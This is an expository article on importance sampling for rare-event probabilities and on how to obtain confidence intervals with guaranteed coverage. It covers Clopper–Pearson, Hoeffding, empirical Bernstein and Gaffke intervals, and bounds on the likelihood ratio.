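# Guaranteed confidence intervals for importance sampling: likelihood-ratio bounds and coupling

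## Estimating a rare failure by sampling from a changed distribution

Importance sampling is a method for estimating a small probability by simulation. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a system fails, and expects perhaps one failure in a billion runs. The engineer simulates an altered system in which failures are common, and weights each failure by a factor that corrects for the change. The estimate is correct on average, but it is harder to determine how far any one estimate may be from the true probability. The confidence interval that software usually reports relies on a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate.

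### Markov chains and statistical model checking

Much of the theory concerns Markov chains. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Write $P(s,s')$ for the probability that the chain moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step. The chain starts in a fixed state $s_0$ and sooner or later enters either a failure state or a safe end state, where it stays for good. The probability $p$ that it ends in failure is a sum over all the paths that lead there:

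$$p=\sum_{\omega\in F}P(\omega),\qquad P(\omega)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\omega_{i-1},\omega_i),$$

where $F$ is the set of failing paths and $n$ is the number of steps in the path $\omega$.

Different kinds of problems take this form. *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking* (Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny, 2012) uses two queues in series as its running example. Customers join the first queue, pass to the second and leave, and "failure" means that five customers are in the system at once before it next empties. *Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) covers machines whose components break down and are repaired. It estimates the probability that the whole machine goes down before it returns to a chosen reference state, and standard theory then gives the mean time to failure from that probability.

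For a small chain nobody needs to simulate. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of ending in failure when the chain starts from state $s$, so that $p=\mu(s_0)$. Then $\mu$ is 1 at the failure state, 0 at the safe state, and everywhere else

$$\mu(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,\mu(s').$$

That is one linear equation per state, and a computer can solve them unless there are too many states. A system of ten components with fifteen possible conditions each has $15^{10}$ states, about 577 billion.

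Statistical model checking avoids the equations by using simulation to estimate the probability that a random system satisfies a stated property. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) describe the basic procedure in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. It draws many random runs from an executable model, records whether the property held in each, and computes a confidence interval from the results. The simulator keeps little more than the current state in memory, so the size of the chain hardly matters.

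### Confidence intervals that hold for every p

A confidence interval is a pair of numbers $l$ and $u$, computed from the $N$ runs by a rule chosen beforehand, such that

$$\Pr\nolimits_p(l\le p\le u)\ \ge\ 1-\delta\qquad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The unknown $p$ is fixed, but the interval's endpoints vary from one batch of runs to the next. $\delta$ is the share of batches in which the user will tolerate an interval that misses $p$. Statisticians call the probability on the left the coverage of the interval.

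The stated coverage must hold for every $p$. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that several textbook intervals reach their stated coverage only as an average over all values of $p$, so coverage can be poor at particular values. Rare failures have $p$ close to zero, and good coverage at $p=0.4$ does not help someone estimating them. Many tools do not apply the stricter standard. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers and found that five of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a method with proven coverage, as did two of the ten that keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough.

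When the data are a count of failures in independent runs, *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) gives limits for the unknown failure probability $p$ that need no approximation. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ runs fail. The upper end $u$ of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the value of $p$ at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have probability $\delta/2$, and the lower end $l$ is the value at which a count of $k$ or more would have probability $\delta/2$. The upper end falls below the true $p$ only if the count is so low that, at the true $p$, a count that low or lower has probability under $\delta/2$. This happens with probability less than $\delta/2$. The same argument applies to the lower end, so the interval misses the true $p$ with probability at most $\delta$. Statisticians call the interval "exact", which Meggendorfer and colleagues find slightly misleading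 because the coverage is higher than $1-\delta$ for many values of $p$.

The case of no failures at all has a simple formula. The lower end is 0, and a user who decided in advance to report only an upper bound can spend the whole of $\delta$ on it. The bound is then the value of $u$ at which $N$ clean runs in a row have probability $\delta$:

$$(1-u)^N=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

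At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about $-3$, so for large $N$ the bound is close to $3/N$. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that never appeared during a drug's trials. (The two-sided interval, with $\delta/2$ on each side, gives about $3.7/N$ instead.) Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the exact formula to plan a trial of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate under the combination is below 31%, which they could not say with only six patients.

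### Why crude Monte Carlo fails on rare events

Crude Monte Carlo simulates the system under its original distribution and counts failures. This takes little computation for probabilities of ordinary size. Budde and colleagues calculate that 9,701 runs are enough for a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval that extends at most about 0.01 either side of its midpoint, whatever the value of $p$. But an error of 0.01 is useless for estimating a failure probability of one in a million.

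Barbot and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no outcome of the experiment gives a usable estimate. With $p = 10^{-13}$ and ten billion runs, the expected number of failures is 0.001. With probability above 0.999, the user sees no failures and estimates $p$ as zero. Otherwise, the user sees at least one failure, and the estimate is at least $10^{-10}$, which is 1,000 times the true value.

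The Clopper–Pearson interval keeps its coverage here. After ten billion clean runs it yields the upper bound $3\times10^{-10}$, which is correct but 3,000 times larger than $p$. The interval is too wide, and only more runs can narrow it. Reijsbergen and colleagues measure the problem by the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by $p$. For a single crude run this is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, and averaging over $N$ runs divides it by $\sqrt N$. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about $100/p$ runs, or $10^{15}$ in the example. At a millisecond per run, that is more than 30,000 years of computing. Seeing even one failure takes on the order of $1/p$ runs, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes.

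The two main remedies are importance splitting and importance sampling. Importance splitting, which *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) develops, leaves the system's probabilities unchanged and copies runs that have come close to failure.

### Reweighting by the likelihood ratio

In importance sampling the user replaces the transition probabilities $P(s,s')$ by others, $Q(s,s')$, under which the chain fails more often. The changed distribution $Q$ is the proposal. Each simulated run then receives a weight, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that run under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. Since the probability of a path is a product of one-step probabilities, the weight is a product as well:

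$$L(\omega)=\frac{P(\omega)}{Q(\omega)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(\omega_{i-1},\omega_i)}{Q(\omega_{i-1},\omega_i)}.$$

The simulator starts with $L=1$ and multiplies by one ratio at every step, so the bookkeeping costs little. A run that ends safely counts as zero. A run that ends in failure counts as its weight, and the estimate of $p$ is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}L(\omega_j)\,\mathbf 1[\omega_j\in F].$$

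The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the run fails and 0 otherwise. For the average to come out right, $Q$ must give positive probability to every failing path that is possible under $P$. It may drop moves into the safe state altogether, because runs that take them contribute nothing anyway. Under that condition the expected value of a single term is

$$\mathbb E_Q\big[L\,\mathbf 1_F\big]=\sum_{\omega\in F,\;Q(\omega)>0}Q(\omega)\,\frac{P(\omega)}{Q(\omega)}$$
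$$=\sum_{\omega\in F}P(\omega)=p,$$

and the average of $N$ such terms has the same expected value. The estimate is unbiased for any permitted $Q$, good or bad.

One example is a chain with three states, "running", "failed" and "finished". From "running", each step leads to "failed" with probability $10^{-6}$, to "finished" with probability 0.099999, and back to "running" with probability 0.9. The chain leaves "running" with probability 0.1 at each step, so the probability that a run ends in failure is $p = 10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$. A thousand crude runs would contain no failure 99% of the time.

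Suppose the proposal now keeps the 0.9 probability of staying and assigns 0.05 each to failing and finishing. Each step spent running contributes a ratio of $0.9/0.9=1$, so only the last step changes the weight. Every failing run, whatever its length, has weight $10^{-6}/0.05=2\times10^{-5}$. On average half of all runs fail, so the expected estimate is half of $2\times10^{-5}$, which is the true failure probability of $10^{-5}$. If 510 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is $1.02\times10^{-5}$, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 100 million runs to match that.

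All failing runs in this example have the same known weight, so $p$ is $2\times10^{-5}$ times the probability of failing under $Q$. That probability is an ordinary proportion, so the Clopper–Pearson method gives a guaranteed confidence interval for it without any approximation. With 510 failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.54. Multiplying its endpoints by the weight gives a 95% interval for $p$ of about $0.96\times10^{-5}$ to $1.08\times10^{-5}$.

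### The zero-variance proposal

One proposal is better than all others. It multiplies each transition probability by the failure probability of the next state and divides by that of the current one:

$$Q^*(s,s')=P(s,s')\,\frac{\mu(s')}{\mu(s)}.$$

The linear equations for $\mu$ ensure that these numbers add up to 1 in every state from which failure is possible. Moves into the safe state get probability zero, since $\mu$ is zero there, and so every run fails. Along a failing run the one-step ratios are $\mu(\omega_{i-1})/\mu(\omega_i)$, and in their product everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

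$$L(\omega)=\frac{\mu(s_0)}{\mu(\text{failed})}=\frac{p}{1}=p.$$

Under $Q^*$, every run returns exactly $p$, so the variance is zero and one run would be enough. In the three-state chain, $Q^*$ stays with probability 0.9, fails with probability $10^{-6}\times1/10^{-5}=0.1$, and never finishes safely.

The user must already know that $p$ is $10^{-5}$ to write down that 0.1. In a larger chain, as Barbot and colleagues remark, the formula requires $\mu$ at all states, even though the user only wanted it at one. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) makes the same point beyond Markov chains, noting that for any non-negative random quantity the variance-minimising distribution depends on the expectation the user wants to estimate.

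The formula is still useful as a target to approximate. *Approximating Zero-Variance Importance Sampling in a Reliability Setting* (2009) and *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems* (2010) both replace the unknown $\mu$ with approximations. Reijsbergen and colleagues replace each $\mu(s')$ with a guess $v(s')$ based on the most likely paths to failure, then rescale so that the probabilities out of each state add up to 1. Barbot and colleagues take their values from a reduced chain, a smaller Markov chain that a computer can solve exactly.

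A poor choice of proposal can be hard to notice. Suppose someone wants shorter runs of the three-state chain and picks a proposal that stays with probability 0.5, fails with 0.25 and finishes with 0.25. Half of all runs still fail, and the estimate is still unbiased. But each stay now multiplies the weight by $0.9/0.5=1.8$, so a run that stays $k$ times before it fails has weight $4\times10^{-6}\times1.8^k$. These weights have no upper limit, and their variance is infinite. About 35% of $p$ comes from runs that stay at least ten times before failing. Under this proposal, such a run has probability 1/2,048, so a batch of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of containing none. The estimate from a batch without one averages $6.5\times10^{-6}$, about a third too low, yet the user has seen some 500 failures and has no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

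The Clopper–Pearson interval does not apply to this second proposal, because the data are now weights of many different sizes rather than a count, and the rare large weights matter most. Barbot and colleagues wrote that earlier importance-sampling methods could not supply a reliable interval for this reason, since nobody knew the distribution of the reweighted outcome. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes rare-event methods as still typically reporting either a point estimate or an interval that is valid only in the limit of many runs. In the three-state chain, the difference between a sound interval and a misleading estimate depended entirely on a fact about the weights, which a user can derive from the transition probabilities but not from a batch of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) likewise relies on a proven upper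 limit on all the weights for its finite-sample guarantee. Such facts may be hard to establish for a system that is too large to solve or that nobody can write down as a table of probabilities. What must a user know about the system, beyond how to simulate it, before $N$ reweighted runs can give a guaranteed interval?

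## Why the usual importance-sampling interval can miss the truth

The interval that usually accompanies an importance-sampling estimate treats the average over the runs as a draw from a normal distribution. Write $Z_j$ for the value that run $j$ contributes, which is its weight if it fails and zero otherwise, so that $\hat p$ is the average of the $Z_j$. The normal-approximation interval is

$$\hat p\ \pm\ z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt N},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(Z_j-\hat p)^2,$$

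where $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution (1.96 for 95% confidence) and $s/\sqrt N$ is the estimated standard error.

The central limit theorem justifies this interval. If the $Z_j$ are independent and have a finite variance $\sigma^2$, their average is close to normal for large $N$, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$. The interval therefore relies on $\sigma$ being finite, $N$ being large enough for the average to be close to normal, and $s$ being close to $\sigma$, but the formula gives an interval even when these conditions fail.

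The second proposal for the three-state chain, which stays with probability 0.5, has infinite variance because the terms of the mean square grow by a factor of $1.8^2/2=1.62$ with each extra stay. Any actual batch of runs still has a finite $s$, so the user still gets an interval. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives an example with infinite-variance weights in which the estimate eventually converges but still makes big jumps after 100,000 draws.

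A finite variance doesn't help much if $N$ is too small, and no single $N$ is large enough for every problem. Budde and colleagues simulated a chain whose expected reward depends on a rare, high-reward outcome. The nominal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true mean only about 39% of the time, which is also the probability that a 1-in-1,000 outcome occurs at least once in 500 runs. If the outcome never occurs, the runs contain no evidence of it.

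### An example with two failure regions

Suppose the system has one random input $x$, standard normal under $P$, and fails when $x>3$ or $x<-3.2$. An engineer who considers only the right-hand region samples from $Q$, a normal distribution centred at 3. The likelihood ratio is $L(x)=e^{4.5-3x}$.

| Failure region | Probability under $P$ | Probability under $Q$ | Weight at the region's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
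| $x>3$ | 0.00135 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| $x<-3.2$ | 0.00069 | $2.8\times10^{-10}$ | 1.3 million |

The true $p$ is about 0.00204. In a batch of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 fail, almost certainly all on the right. The estimate comes out near 0.00135, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.00130 to 0.00140. The true $p$ lies about 28 estimated standard errors above the estimate, even though the narrow interval makes the estimate look precise.

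The batch has about a 3 in a million chance of containing a left-hand failure. If it does, that one run pushes the estimate of $p$, a probability, above 130 and widens the interval so much that it extends below zero and includes $p$. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers $p$ only about 0.0003% of the time.

The variance is finite here, with a true $\sigma$ of about 58, but the typical batch gives an $s$ of 0.0025 because nearly all of the variance comes from a region that the batch never reached. For a long time, more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A million runs shrink it to about 0.001345 to 0.001355, and a left-hand failure appears only once in 3.5 billion runs on average. Crude Monte Carlo does better in this case, since 10,000 runs would produce about 20 failures, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 failures is 0.0012 to 0.0031, which is wide but contains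 $p$.

The example is an instance of a theorem in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021). In the theorem, the edges of the two regions are at $\gamma$ and $-k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true variance divided by $p^2$ grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially in $\gamma$, the estimate approaches the probability of the right-hand region alone, and the same ratio computed from the sample grows only about as fast as $\gamma$.

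Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe the same effect for averages of many independent variables. When the sample is too small, importance sampling in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event, consisting of the failures that $Q$ can produce in that many runs. In their two-sided example, accuracy improves with the sample size, stays flat until the sampler reaches the far side, and then improves again. A user who samples until the estimated relative variance is small enough may well stop while accuracy is flat.

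### Why the runs cannot reveal the problem

No check on the same runs can reliably catch this, so the user needs a fact from outside the data. Suppose a second system fails only when $x>3$, so that its $p$ really is 0.00135. Under $Q$, 10,000 runs of the two systems produce identical data except with probability of about 3 in a million. When the data are identical, any rule that computes a narrow interval from them gives the same interval for both systems, and that interval can't contain both values of $p$.

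Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a small estimated variance doesn't guarantee that the estimate has converged. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every $P$ and $Q$, at which the estimated variance of $\hat p$ falls below the tolerance with high probability. Convergence can require an arbitrarily large sample, so a check based on the estimated variance can pass long before the estimate converges. The sample size in the theorem is so large (up to about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1) that the result is more a proof of principle than a practical warning.

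In their numerical example, they draw from a binomial distribution with 100 trials and success probability 0.5, and reweight to success probability 0.7 to estimate a quantity that equals exactly 1. The estimated standard error stays fairly small up to a million draws, but the true standard error at a million draws, calculated from the binomial formula, is about 1.7.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. They also give a counterexample to this check, in which all outcomes but one have the same weight and the remaining outcome has half the probability. The check misses the problem in the two-region example too, because the largest share in the failing runs is only about 0.0008.

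Chatterjee and Diaconis show how many runs are enough. For a rare event, $N$ must be about $e^D$, where $D$ is the average of $\ln(L/p)$ over failing runs drawn from $P$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $P$ conditioned on failure and $Q$). This holds when $\ln L$ stays close to its average over those runs. In the two-region example, the log weights form two distant clusters, so the condition fails, and $e^D$ is only about 2,200. Chatterjee and Diaconis also say that computing $D$ takes detailed knowledge of the distribution, and users are sampling because they lack that knowledge.

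### Long paths make the weights degenerate

In a Markov chain, the weight is a likelihood ratio with one factor per step. Andradóttir, Heyman and Ott (1995) point out in *On the Choice of Alternative Measures in Importance Sampling with Markov Chains* that this ratio always has expected value one, but that for any pair of chains worth considering, there is a path length at which it is close to zero with probability close to one.

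A coin example shows how both can be true. Let $P$ toss a fair coin at every step, and let $Q$ toss heads with probability 0.6. Heads multiplies the weight by $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$ and tails by $0.5/0.4=1.25$. The average factor under $Q$ is exactly 1, but the average of its logarithm is about $-0.02$. The logarithms add along the path, so after 1,000 tosses a typical weight is about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion. The expected weight is still 1. Under $Q$, fewer than one path in a thousand has a weight above 1, and these paths contribute more than 99.9% of the expected value. The mean square of the weight grows by about 4% per toss, reaching roughly $5\times10^{17}$ after 1,000 tosses.

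This growth is typical. Glynn (1994), in *Importance Sampling for Markov Chains*, finds that for finite chains the variance usually grows at least exponentially with the simulated time. Andradóttir and colleagues show that for the ratio to stay well behaved at every path length, $Q$ has to approach $P$ as the paths get longer. A proposal that close to $P$ can't make failures much more common.

These results concern the weight over all paths, whereas the estimate of $p$ uses only the failing ones. The zero-variance proposal gives every failing path the weight $p$, whatever its length, so long paths don't rule out good importance sampling. But a proposal that is slightly wrong at each step will be badly wrong over a thousand steps, and the sample variance again fails to reveal this because the paths with large weights rarely appear in the sample.

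### Under-estimation by black-box methods

An engineer who knew about both regions in the example could have sampled from both. Arief and colleagues study systems for which nobody has a list of such regions, and their main case is self-driving software. They call a system a black box if its internal logic is unknown or too complicated to analyse, although the user knows and can change the distribution of its inputs.

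General-purpose methods for such systems search for the failure region automatically. The cross-entropy method searches a chosen family, such as the Gaussians, for the proposal closest to the zero-variance one. It fits a proposal to the runs that reach an easier event, uses that proposal to sample a harder event, and repeats until it reaches the failure event. If the family is too simple to cover every failure region, or if the fitting converges on only some of them, the final proposal has the same defect as $Q$ in the two-region example. Importance splitting uses no proposal, but the versions that Arief and colleagues consider depend on random moves to spread the copied runs through the failure region. Arief and colleagues know of no proof of efficiency that accounts for these moves.

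They tested this on a two-dimensional problem with two separate most-likely ways to fail and failure probabilities as low as $4\times10^{-24}$. With a total of 30,000 runs, the cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found one of the two and gave estimates about 50% too low. It reported a relative error below 5% in most of the settings. Splitting came out 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy method with a mixture of two Gaussians did well, but someone has to know that two is the right number. (The remedy that Arief and colleagues propose uses an assumption about the shape of the failure region.)

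Researchers in statistical model checking knew of this danger earlier. In *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012) say that a good proposal must produce failing paths often, and in nearly the same relative proportions as the original system does. They warn that a proposal can meet the first requirement without the second, which leaves the user with gross errors and too much confidence. Their extreme case is a proposal that simulates just one failing path. Every run then has the same weight, so the sample variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single wrong number.

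### Properties that fall short of a guarantee

An estimator can have other good properties and still give an unsound interval. The property people most often mistake for a guarantee is unbiasedness. The estimate in the two-region example is unbiased, because over many batches of 10,000 runs it averages exactly $p$. But a user has only one batch, and almost every batch gives about 0.00135. The missing 0.00069 comes from the three batches in a million that contain a left-hand failure, whose estimates average about 243.

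Reduced variance is more useful, provided that someone has proved it. If $V$ is a proven upper limit on the variance of a single run, Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$\Pr\!\left(|\hat p-p|\ge\sqrt{\frac{V}{N\delta}}\right)\le\delta,$$

which is a guaranteed interval, if a wide one. The trouble is that users normally estimate the variance from the same runs. In the two-region example the sample variance is about 330 times smaller than that of crude Monte Carlo, while the true variance is 1.7 million times larger. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that approximating the variance of the estimator is usually a harder problem than the original one.

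Theorists often prove efficiency as $p$ tends to zero. An estimator has bounded relative error if the relative error of one run stays below some constant along a whole sequence of ever rarer problems. Logarithmic efficiency is weaker and asks only that

$$\liminf_{p\to0}\ \frac{\ln \mathbb E_Q[Z^2]}{\ln p}\ \ge\ 2,$$

so that the mean square shrinks about as fast as $p^2$, give or take factors that grow more slowly than any power of $1/p$. Either property would rule out the proposal in the two-region example. But they describe a sequence of problems, and the user has one problem and a fixed $N$. A mean square of $2p^2$ and one of $1{,}000{,}000\,p^2$ both count as bounded relative error, and the latter takes about a million times as many runs for the same accuracy. A proof yields an interval only if it states the constant.

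The effective sample size is a diagnostic that users compute from the weights. With $\bar w_j$ for the weight of run $j$ divided by the sum of all the weights, it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j \bar w_j^2}.$$

The effective sample size formula gives $N$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single run has all the weight. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, re-examined the derivation and concluded that it relies on so many assumptions and approximations that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation of what it is supposed to measure. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) repeats a related criticism, that diagnostics based on weights alone don't account for where the samples lie or what the user wants to average.

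A high effective sample size can even be a symptom of the problem. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) considers a target distribution made of eight well-separated clusters and a sampler that matches one of them exactly. The weights are then nearly constant, so the effective sample size is 98% to 99.6% of the maximum even though the sampler misses 87% of the probability. Trained neural samplers that covered two of the eight clusters reached 91% to 97% of the maximum while missing 78% to 87% of the probability. In the two-region example, the formula gives about 2,300 for the roughly 5,000 failing runs, which is too high to raise concern.

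### Approximate intervals in model-checking tools

Verification software often uses approximate intervals. Budde and colleagues call an interval method sound if it achieves its stated coverage for every $p$. Intervals based on the central limit theorem are unsound even for plain counts of failures. The Wilson interval with a continuity correction is one of the better approximations, but Meggendorfer and colleagues confirmed that its coverage is still too low at high confidence levels when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

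The stopping rule can also invalidate an otherwise valid method. Some tools recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee even for the Clopper–Pearson interval, because its width depends on the same data as its position. UPPAAL SMC, a widely used tool, worked this way by default.

For importance sampling, the more relevant part of the survey of tools by Budde and colleagues concerns expected rewards, where each run returns a number instead of a yes or no. A reweighted run is of this type. Five of the tools could estimate an expected reward from a fixed number of runs. Two of them used Hoeffding's inequality, which is sound but requires known limits on the reward, and three used a normal or Student's $t$ interval. (One of those three, MODES, belongs to the researchers' own group of tools, and they have since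 replaced its default with a sound method.)

Budde and colleagues also explain that if the values have no upper limit and the user knows nothing else about their distribution, no method can guarantee coverage for the mean, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample may be large enough to dominate the mean. A better formula therefore cannot fix the approximate intervals. If the user knows a lower and an upper limit, methods with guaranteed coverage exist. For a reweighted run, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the largest weight that a failing run can have. The two-region example has no upper limit, because $e^{4.5-3x}$ grows without bound as $x$ falls.

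## Intervals from a known bound on the likelihood ratio

Suppose the user can prove that no failing run has a weight above some number $M$. Then each run contributes a value $Z_j$ between 0 and $M$. Dividing these values by $M$ gives independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $p/M$. The user can take any interval with proven coverage for the mean of such numbers and multiply its endpoints by $M$ to get a guaranteed interval for $p$.

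We can use the system from the previous section, which fails only when $x>3$, as a test case, with the same proposal centred at 3. The weight $e^{4.5-3x}$ falls as $x$ grows, so in the failure region it is bounded by its value at $x=3$, which gives $M=e^{-4.5}\approx0.0111$. The true $p$ is 0.00135.

### Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, uses only the limits on the values. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

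$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0136, so the interval extends 0.00015 on either side of the estimate. Its width doesn't depend on the data. Values between 0 and 0.0111 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.0056, but here the standard deviation is only 0.0025, so the interval is wider than necessary.

Bennett's inequality takes advantage of a small variance, but the user has to know the true variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance $s^2$. Rescaled from the unit interval to values between 0 and $M$, their bound is

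$$p\ \le\ \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{7M\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same margin works for a lower bound, and a two-sided interval spends $\delta/2$ on each side, which turns $\ln(2/\delta)$ into $\ln(4/\delta)$.

The sample variance was exactly what misled the user in the two-region example, so it may seem odd to rely on it again. The difference is $M$. Maurer and Pontil prove that for values between 0 and $M$, the true standard deviation exceeds $s$ by more than

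$$M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N-1}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. A region that the runs have missed can hold only so much variance if no run in it can weigh more than $M$. Inserting this limit into Bennett's inequality, with half of $\delta$ for each of the two statements, gives the bound above. Bennett's own additive term has the factor 1/3, and the uncertainty about the variance adds another 2, which makes 7/3.

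The additive term shrinks like $1/N$ and the square-root term like $1/\sqrt N$, so the additive term matters most in small samples. In the test case, Hoeffding's interval is narrower than the empirical Bernstein interval when there are fewer than about 200 runs. At 10,000 runs the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.000085, a little over half of Hoeffding's.

### Thinning the failures to a count

The Clopper–Pearson interval seemed out of reach because the data were weights of many sizes. With a known $M$ the user can turn them back into a count by discarding some of the failures at random. For each failing run, the simulator draws a random number and keeps the run with probability $L(\omega)/M$, which is never above 1. The probability that a run from $Q$ both fails and survives this draw is

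$$\sum_{\omega\in F}Q(\omega)\,\frac{L(\omega)}{M}=\frac1M\sum_{\omega\in F}P(\omega)=\frac pM.$$

The runs are independent, so the number of survivors is binomial with $N$ trials and success probability $p/M$. The user computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for that probability and multiplies both ends by $M$. In the test case, about 5,000 of 10,000 runs fail and about 1,215 survive, which gives an interval for $p$ from 0.00128 to 0.00142.

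In the three-state chain of the first section, every failing run had weight $M$, so thinning keeps them all and gives the interval computed there. When the weights differ, thinning loses information and raises the variance of a run's contribution to $p(M-p)$, the largest possible for a random variable between 0 and $M$ with mean $p$.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, use the same method to bound a classifier's error on one distribution using labelled images from another. They keep each image with probability weight$/b$, treat the kept images as draws from the target distribution, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the errors among them. Because they thin all the images, $b$ must be at least the largest weight over every possible input. For a failure probability, safe runs count as zero anyway, so $M$ only has to bound the weights of failing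 runs.

The extra randomness from thinning is somewhat unattractive, since two people with the same runs can report different intervals. Park and colleagues draw the random numbers once, and their guarantee accounts for the chance of a misleading draw. The guarantee no longer holds if a user repeats the thinning until the interval looks good.

### An interval that needs no random discarding

A better option has been available since July 2026, when Vlassis and Thomas proved Norbert Gaffke's 2005 conjecture that his test for the mean of non-negative values is valid at every sample size. Learned-Miller and Thomas had independently arrived at the corresponding interval in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019), but could prove its coverage only for special cases.

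To get the upper end, the user adds one artificial value, $M$, to the $N$ observed values. The user then averages the $N+1$ values with random shares, drawn uniformly from all sets of non-negative shares that add to 1, and takes the $1-\delta/2$ quantile of this average. The lower end works the same way, with an artificial value of 0 and the $\delta/2$ quantile. The quantile is a fixed number, so two people with the same runs get the same interval. When every observed value is either 0 or $M$, the result is the Clopper–Pearson interval.

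Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data*, prove that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the normal-approximation interval for large $N$. They also prove that a valid rule exists that is never worse and sometimes strictly better, but they do not provide a generally shorter interval.

The table compares the methods on a typical batch of 10,000 runs of the test case, one whose estimate and standard deviation match the true values. All the intervals have a nominal confidence of 95%.

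| Method | Interval for $p$ | Proven coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.00130 to 0.00140 | no |
| Hoeffding | 0.00120 to 0.00150 | yes, given $M$ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.00126 to 0.00143 | yes, given $M$ |
| Thinning and Clopper–Pearson | 0.00128 to 0.00142 | yes, given $M$ |
| Gaffke | 0.00130 to 0.00140 | yes, given $M$ |
| Crude Monte Carlo, 13 failures | 0.0007 to 0.0022 | yes, without $M$ |

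At this sample size the guarantee adds almost nothing to the width. The differences are larger in small samples. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, computed exact coverage and average width for observations that take the values 0, ½ and 1. With 30 observations and 95% confidence, the average width was 0.27 for Gaffke's interval, 0.47 for Hoeffding's and 0.85 for the empirical Bernstein interval. Student's $t$ interval was slightly narrower than Gaffke's, at 0.25, but for some distributions it contained the mean only 31% of the time.

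### A small M is already a bound on p

The choice among these formulas matters less than the size of $M$. If none of the failures survives thinning, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about $3M/N$. Certifying a failure probability of one in a billion from 10,000 runs therefore requires an $M$ of at most about $3.3\times10^{-6}$. More generally, $E_Q[Z^2]\le M\,E_Q[Z]=Mp$, so the variance of one run divided by $p^2$ is at most $M/p-1$. For crude Monte Carlo, this ratio is $1/p-1$. With a known $M$, estimating $p$ is therefore at worst as hard as using crude Monte Carlo to estimate the probability of an event that occurs with probability $p/M$.

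The important quantity is thus the size of the failing runs' weights relative to $p$. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) centers on this quantity by replacing the ordinary likelihood ratio of $P$ to $Q$ with the ratio of $P$ conditioned on failure to $Q$, which equals $L/p$ on a failing run.

$M$ cannot be arbitrarily small, because

$$p=E_Q\big[L\,\mathbf 1_F\big]\ \le\ M\,Q(F)\ \le\ M.$$

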